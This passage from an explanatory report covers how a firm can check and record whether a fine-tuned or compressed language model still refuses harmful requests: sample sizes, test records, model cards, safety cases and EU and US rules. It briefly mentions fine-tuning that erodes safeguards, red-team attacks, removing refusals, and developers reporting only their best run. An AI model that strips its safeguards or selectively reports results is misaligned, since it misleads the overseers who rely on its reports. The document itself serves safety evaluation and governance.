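The lender won't know c, the share of outcomes that change, in advance, so it needs a small pilot to estimate it. It should also run the original model twice and compare the outcomes, as Kaplan does, because sampling alone changes some of them. If 4% change between two runs of the same model, even a carefully chosen modification won't bring c much below 4%. With 200 prompts and a c of 6%, a small team can realistically test for a margin of about 4 percentage points.

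### Choosing the margin

A margin sets how much extra harm is acceptable, and it's easier to judge as a number of incidents. With 100 harmful requests a month, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to two more harmful answers a month. The lender might accept that for clumsy general advice, but probably not for discriminatory reasons in rejection letters. Those could affect far more than 100 applicants if they appeared in response to ordinary requests.

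The margin also has to be reasonable relative to the original rate. If the original model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of requests, a 2-point margin would allow 2.5%, five times the original rate. For rare and severe harms, an absolute limit is better. The modified model should have no failures across enough requests to put an acceptable upper bound on its failure rate. If even 3,000 requests wouldn't give an acceptable bound, the lender needs protection that doesn't depend on the model's refusals, such as denying the assistant access to the tool that could cause the harm.

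Each new version should be compared with the same original model. If the lender compares each update only with the one before and allows harm to rise by 2 points each time, five updates could add 10 points of harm without failing a test.

### Many behaviours and related prompts

If the lender tests 20 behaviours for a decline at the 5% significance level and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when the tests are independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers two corrections. Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next smallest with 5%/19 and so on, counting declines as significant until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

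These corrections help a team decide which apparent declines to investigate. They also make real harm harder to detect, so they are a poor reason to ignore a decline.

A launch rule that requires every behaviour to pass its own non-inferiority test needs no such correction. If any behaviour is worse by its full margin, the chance of a wrong launch is at most 5%. But a good model can easily fail this rule. With ten independent behaviours at 80% power each, an unchanged model passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 2,000 prompts per behaviour with the 2-point margin, instead of 930. The lender may prefer to reserve tight margins for the few behaviours that matter most.

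A single score averaged over all behaviours can hide changes in some of them, though it would take less work. In a preliminary run, Kaplan fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice, and the overall score across seven behaviours did not change, although two of them shifted clearly.

Prompts that resemble each other provide less information than their number suggests. If the assistant declines "How do I forge a payslip?", it will probably decline five rewordings too. Kaplan's test of self-interest has 180 prompts, but they are six paraphrases each of 30 questions, so the analysis treats them as 30 independent units. A common approximation is

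effective number = N / (1 + (g − 1) × r)

where g is the number of prompts in each group and r is how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.5, the 180 prompts are worth about 51 independent ones, and a test that needs 930 independent prompts would need over 3,200 paraphrases.

Counting repeated answers to a question as independent also makes results look too precise, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warned early on. The remedy is to resample whole groups of answers when estimating the error. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), for example, keeps all the answers to a question together.

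### What a larger sample can't fix

All these calculations assume the test prompts are a fair sample of those the assistant will receive. A bound of 1% from 300 English requests by loan officers isn't reliable for applicants writing in Spanish, and testing 3,000 more requests from loan officers wouldn't change that.

Adding questions also doesn't help when the test configuration hides the problem. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the share of good answers on self-interest differed by 1.2 points, which was within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same weights did 30 points worse. The first test could already detect a change of about 3 points, so more questions would only have made its reassuring result more precise.

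The 1% bound doesn't apply to attackers either. As Broadwater notes, repeated sampling measures how often the assistant fails on a fixed set of prompts, while an attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal and keeps whatever works. The lender can give skilled testers a fixed number of hours to break the assistant and record what they tried, but even if they all failed, the lender couldn't calculate how often the next attacker would succeed.

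## How should the limits of what was verified be recorded?

Suppose the lender's engineers finish testing and write in the launch file, "The model retains its safety training." A manager who reads this a year later can't tell which version they tested, what they asked it or how much harm they were willing to accept. The engineers could have written this instead (all figures about the lender in this section are invented):

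> The 4-bit loan assistant gave harmful answers to 46 of 930 harmful requests in English (4.9%), and the original model gave harmful answers to 42 (4.5%). For requests of this kind, the test rules out a rise of 2 percentage points or more at the 5% significance level. Nobody has tested other languages or long conversations.

This version is less comforting, but a reader can check it, repeat it and see when it stops applying.

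### The rating on a safe

The TL-15 safe rating that Qi and colleagues use as an example works the same way. It covers 15 minutes of expert attack with common tools, so a buyer can't infer from it how the safe would withstand a longer attack or other tools.

The lender could write a similar claim about deliberate misuse: "Two experienced testers, using only the chat window, spent eight hours each trying to get instructions for forging a payslip, and failed." Like the rating, this specifies the attackers, their means and their time.

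The comparison is imperfect. Fifteen minutes is a useful figure for a safe because a burglar has to work next to it, where an alarm or a guard may interrupt. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can work on it undisturbed for months, and in the re-tests described earlier, defended models became more harmful when the attack went on for longer. A burglar also has to start again on each new safe, whereas anyone can paste a prompt that has worked for someone else.

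A claim about a model needs more detail than a safe's label, above all the exact configuration and the date. A safe stays much the same after certification, but an engineer can change an assistant's behaviour by editing one setting. Laboratories also rate safes against a common standard. Language models have no such standard, so "eight hours with two testers" means little unless the reader knows how skilled the testers were.

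### A sample record

The lender's record might begin like this.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| System tested | Loan assistant 7, file checksum beginning 4f9c |
| History | Open model with eight billion weights, fine-tuned on 3,000 loan files, patched with a weight repair, then compressed |
| Precision | 4-bit AWQ weights, averaging 4.3 bits each; activations and cache at 16 bits |
| Configuration | Live server and prompt template, system prompt 12, temperature 0.7, no guard model |
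| Comparison | The original download at 16 bits, with the same prompts and settings |
| Language | English |
| Judge | Two members of staff, with model names hidden; they agreed on 192 of the 200 answers that both read |
| Pass marks | Fixed on 2 March, before testing began |
| Earlier attempts | Three versions, all of which gave too many harmful answers |
| Testers | The lender's own engineers, whose manager wanted to launch in April |
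| Risk accepted by | Head of lending, 20 March |
| Void if | Anyone changes the weights, precision, serving software, template, system prompt or group of users |

The history matters because many people may have changed an open model before the lender downloads it. Casper and colleagues warn that such models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries, which makes it hard to tell who is accountable for a harm. If the lender had started from another firm's fine-tuned version, it should also list that firm's changes or say that it doesn't know them.

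Teams are likely to leave out their earlier attempts, although a pass on the fourth try is weaker evidence than a pass on the first. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, found two published models whose documentation stated that each came from the best of three training runs but gave results only for that run. They argue that developers should count every run, including discarded ones.

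They also want a named party to accept the risk, because the people who choose a tolerable failure rate often don't suffer from the failures. In the sample, the engineers ran the tests but the head of lending accepted the risk. If a biased letter later reaches an applicant, the lender knows who decided the evidence was good enough.

The record then lists each claim separately, with its evidence and status.

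| Claim | Evidence (invented) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers are less than 2 points more common than from the original | 46 of 930, against 42; upper limit of the rise is 1.8 points | Verified here |
| It declines no more than 4% of loan officers' ordinary requests | 6 of 400, or 1.5% (95% interval 0.7–3.2%) | Verified here |
| It withstands two testers with chat access for eight hours each | No successful attack | Verified here |
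| No more than 1% of its rejection letters show bias | 7 of 300, or 2.3% (95% interval 1.1–4.7%) | Tested and failed |
| The repair survives another round of fine-tuning | The paper's result for a different model at 16 bits | Reported by the author only |
| It is as safe in Spanish as in English | None | Not tested |
| It stays safe in long conversations | None | Not tested |

The lender should store the seven biased letters with the record, because whoever tries to fix the problem will learn more from them than from the 2.3% figure.

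### How the four statuses affect a launch

| Status | What the lender knows | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Verified here | Its own version met the pass mark in the recorded configuration | Rely on the result within those limits |
| Reported by the author only | The defence worked on someone else's model | Use the result to choose what to try, but not to justify the launch |
| Tested and failed | Its own version missed the pass mark | Fix the problem, or switch off the feature it affects |
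| Not tested | Nothing | Test it, prevent that use, or have a named person accept the risk |

With this record, the lender could launch the assistant for English-speaking loan officers but switch off rejection letters until it has fixed the bias. It could keep the assistant away from Spanish-speaking applicants and limit conversations to a few turns. The claim about further fine-tuning won't matter until the lender next retrains the model.

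"Verified here" should describe only independent tests of the lender's own configuration. A contractor's test of the exact file counts, but a supplier's test of its own product doesn't, even if the supplier used the same file.

An honestly reported result may not carry over to a new setting. Choi and colleagues trained BERT-base, a small, older language model, to detect false answers to questions, and all 59 runs reached the accuracy the researchers required. When they used the same procedure on dialogues, 20 of 29 runs fell short. The runs measured a classifier's accuracy, so they are not direct evidence about refusals, but a guard model is also a classifier and could fail in the same way.

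A result that is too imprecise to meet the pass mark also belongs under "tested and failed", with a note of the reason. In an example from Choi and colleagues, 3 of 59 training runs failed. That is about 5%, below the 10% limit they had set, but the upper bound on the true failure rate was 11.0%, so they recorded the claim as "not established". Another set-up failed in 12 of 59 runs. They would settle the first case with more runs and the second by changing the training. A lender that recorded only "failed" for both would lose that distinction.

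They compare the "not established" verdict to the statement on a medicine label that a drug's safety in children has not been established. A doctor reading it concludes neither that the drug harms children nor that it's safe for them. "Not tested" should work the same way. It can't block every launch, since nobody can test everything, so the decision depends on how bad the untested failure could be. The head of lending might reasonably accept the risk of clumsy answers in long conversations, but should probably not accept an untested tool that can change credit files.

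People tend to read a blank space as a pass. The lender can prevent this by listing the behaviours before testing and marking them all "not tested". Each status changes only when someone adds evidence. If a later change voids the record, the statuses go back to "not tested" and the old results stay on file as history.

### When the lender retrains

The sample record covers one checkpoint. If the lender retrains every few months, each new checkpoint needs its own record, even if the engineers use the same settings.

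Choi and colleagues propose a further document, a "recipe card", for the training procedure. The developer sets a pass mark and a tolerable failure rate, trains the model many times with different seeds, and reports how many runs failed. To show with 90% confidence that no more than 10% of runs fail, a developer needs at least 22 runs without a failure. A limit of 5% at 95% confidence requires 59, and 1% at 99% confidence requires 459.

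The usual summaries would take less work but can badly mislead. Choi and colleagues trained 36 combinations of model and amount of data 59 times each. In 27 of the 36, the average score cleared the pass mark, but in 15 of those 27, more than one run in ten missed it. In one case, most runs scored about 0.97 and about one in five fell below 0.70, so almost no runs scored near the average of 0.88.

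Few lenders will fine-tune a model 22 times and test every result. Testing each checkpoint before deployment protects users just as well, as long as someone does it. The recipe card makes more sense for a company that fine-tunes models automatically for hundreds of customers and might not examine each one.

### Model cards, system cards and safety cases

The lender can use an existing format, such as a model card or a system card. A model card accompanies a model and describes its purpose, training, performance and limits. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, and most of the widely downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, now have one. A system card covers a whole product, including the filters and standing instructions around the model. Large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish one with each major release.

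A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written them for decades. The lender's safety case might claim that the assistant is safe enough for loan officers to draft documents in English, for three reasons: it seldom gives harmful answers, an officer reads every draft before it goes out, and the assistant has no tools that could alter a file. The test record supports only the first reason. A reviewer might then ask how carefully tired officers read after dozens of drafts, which no test of the model could measure.

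| Format | What it covers | Its main weakness for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model | Seldom covers the live settings, and may describe an earlier version |
| System card | A developer's whole product | Stops applying when someone modifies the model or runs it differently |
| Safety case | The argument for one use | Takes longer to write, and is only as good as its evidence |
| Test record | Results for one configuration | Doesn't show that the results are good enough for the intended use |

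A small team could start with the test record and add a one-page safety case. The safety case matters more as the stakes rise, because the team must use it to explain why its results justify the launch. It can go wrong if the team settles on the conclusion first and then looks for arguments. Asking someone outside the team to challenge the case partly guards against this.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a template called a safety card, which would suit the lender better than an ordinary model card. It has a space for what the developer didn't evaluate, with prompts about other languages, tools and specialist fields. It also records whether anyone compared the model's safety with the original's. A notice on the card says that the results apply only to one release and checkpoint, and that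 anyone who fine-tunes the model must update or replace the card.

The template has fields for the size of the test set, the judge and the date, but not for the judge's error rate. It also makes safety scores optional and gives more weight to a model's origins. That may suit a publisher describing a model to strangers, but a lender deciding whether to launch needs the scores.

### How often do cards report new safety tests?

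No survey seems to have counted how many fine-tuned or compressed models come with new safety tests. Several have counted something close to it.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and 75.2% had some safety-specific content, but this was often a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of how the model was tested. The most popular models were no better documented than the others. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) similarly reports that about 65% of 100 model cards on the same site mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

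The figures are much lower in larger samples, which include more obscure models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a model's components and properties, for about 98,000 models. Only 9.76% had an entry for safety risk assessment. The true share is probably higher, because none had an entry for intended use even though many model cards describe it, so the extraction software must have missed some information.

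*Safety Direction Adapter* provides the most relevant count. It collected fine-tuned versions of popular open models, kept the model cards that contained certain keywords, and used a language model to check whether each card documented any safety-related aim or measure.

| Original model | Fine-tuned versions found | Cards documenting a safety aim or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Four models with one to two billion weights | 2,688 | 147 (5.5%) |
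| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 324 (9.7%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 12 (9.1%) |

Even these percentages likely overstate how many developers ran new safety tests. A developer can describe a safety measure without testing it, and some of the "safety" notes describe removing safety measures. One model chosen for closer study counts as having a safety note even though its developer deliberately removed its refusals. The keyword filter and the automated check will also have missed some cards, but probably not enough to change the overall finding. A lender that downloads someone else's fine-tuned model should assume that nobody has tested its safety since the fine-tuning, unless the card shows otherwise.

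That count did not include compressed versions. Ferrara writes that developers evaluate a model at full precision and rarely recheck the compressed version. This observation fits the lack of published results, but no count supports it.

Choi and colleagues drew 200 fine-tuned models at random from the 5,000 most downloaded and found that half of the model cards used a template that the training software fills in automatically. More than half of the cards listed a random seed, which hardly any reader needs, but only three gave results from more than one training run. Developers apparently publish what their software writes for them. If testing software automatically produced a safety record that included the checksum and precision, many more models might come with one.

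### What the rules ask of those who modify models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. A firm that fine-tunes such a model could also become a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines says this happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification takes more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original.

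The modifier often doesn't know that figure. The law firm Freshfields explains that a modifier that can't estimate it should instead use a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models.

The lender is nowhere near either limit. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight for each token. If its 3,000 loan files average 1,000 tokens and the model goes through them three times, the total is

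6 × 8,000,000,000 × 9,000,000 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁷ operations

A third of 10²³ is about 77,000 times as much. Ordinary rounding involves no training, so compressing the model this way wouldn't take the lender over the limit either.

This criterion measures the computing power used to modify a model, so a firm can fall below the threshold and still have made its model much less safe. Training on the ten examples that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards would have used a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to count as a provider. The Commission presents the high threshold as a way to let firms build on existing models without heavy paperwork, which is a reasonable aim.

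A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only the changes it made and the new training data it used. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, including evaluating the model and testing it against attacks.

The rules normally require providers to give firms that build on their models information about the models' capabilities and limits. Providers may be exempt if they release a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence and it doesn't pose systemic risk. A lender using such a model may therefore have no legal right to that information.

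The guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

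All of this concerns general-purpose models. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A European lender therefore needs legal advice about its assistant, however little fine-tuning it does.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance, and much of its recent work on AI testing is still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft from January 2026, written partly for firms that deploy AI. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals, which is closer to what the lender needs. The newest draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for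 Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced in November, is about measuring how much AI improves people's abilities. ("SI" is the US government's current term for AI.)

International guidance doesn't fill the gap, because NAAIMES (2026), from the network of public AI institutes, excludes even automated refusal tests. The lender can adopt good practices from all of these documents, but none contains a ready-made standard for showing that a modified model still refuses what it should.

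### Should evaluations have to name the precision?

Ferrara found problems in open-ended answers that standard safety checks didn't reveal, and proposes that every evaluation state the precision and configuration of the version tested. Laws such as the AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on evaluations, but a developer can evaluate a model at full precision and release a heavily compressed version. A certificate that omits the precision may therefore describe a model that nobody outside the company uses.

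A label such as "4-bit" isn't enough to record how compressed a model is. In the cases Ferrara examined, labels understated the real compression by a factor of 3 to 14. The label on the Qwen file described earlier overstated it, since the file was labelled 4-bit but averaged 5.2 bits per weight. The sample record above therefore gives a measured average next to the format name.

Ferrara calls this a small request that takes little effort, which is true if it means writing down the precision of a test that someone has already run. Testing every version that a developer releases would take far more work. If a publisher offers seven levels of compression and has people read 930 answers for each, the reading would take about 54 hours at half a minute an answer. A sensible compromise is to test the most popular versions and mark the others "not tested".

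Chae and colleagues acknowledge a broader objection to compulsory disclosure, based on research showing that nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform people while imposing costs and crowding out more useful information. They reply that model cards are for developers, who are better able to use them. That seems right for a lender with engineers, though less so for a small firm that buys a finished assistant and has nobody to interpret the card. Chae and colleagues also accept that companies choose what to report about themselves, and suggest outside audits as a check.

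Disclosure could also help attackers. A hostile user who reads that nobody has tested Spanish knows where to start, and can reuse any published prompt that worked. Some defences are risky to publish too. *Safety Direction Adapter* acknowledges that its patches could be misused, since the same kind of direction that strengthens refusals can also weaken them.

There is little point in keeping the model's precision secret, though, because anyone who has the weights can work it out from the file, and someone who only has a chat window gains little from knowing it. The lender can keep a full record for its own staff, auditors and regulators, and give customers a shorter one with the configuration, the statuses and the number of failures. In the shorter version, the lender should state that it has withheld the successful attacks, so that customers don't assume there weren't any.
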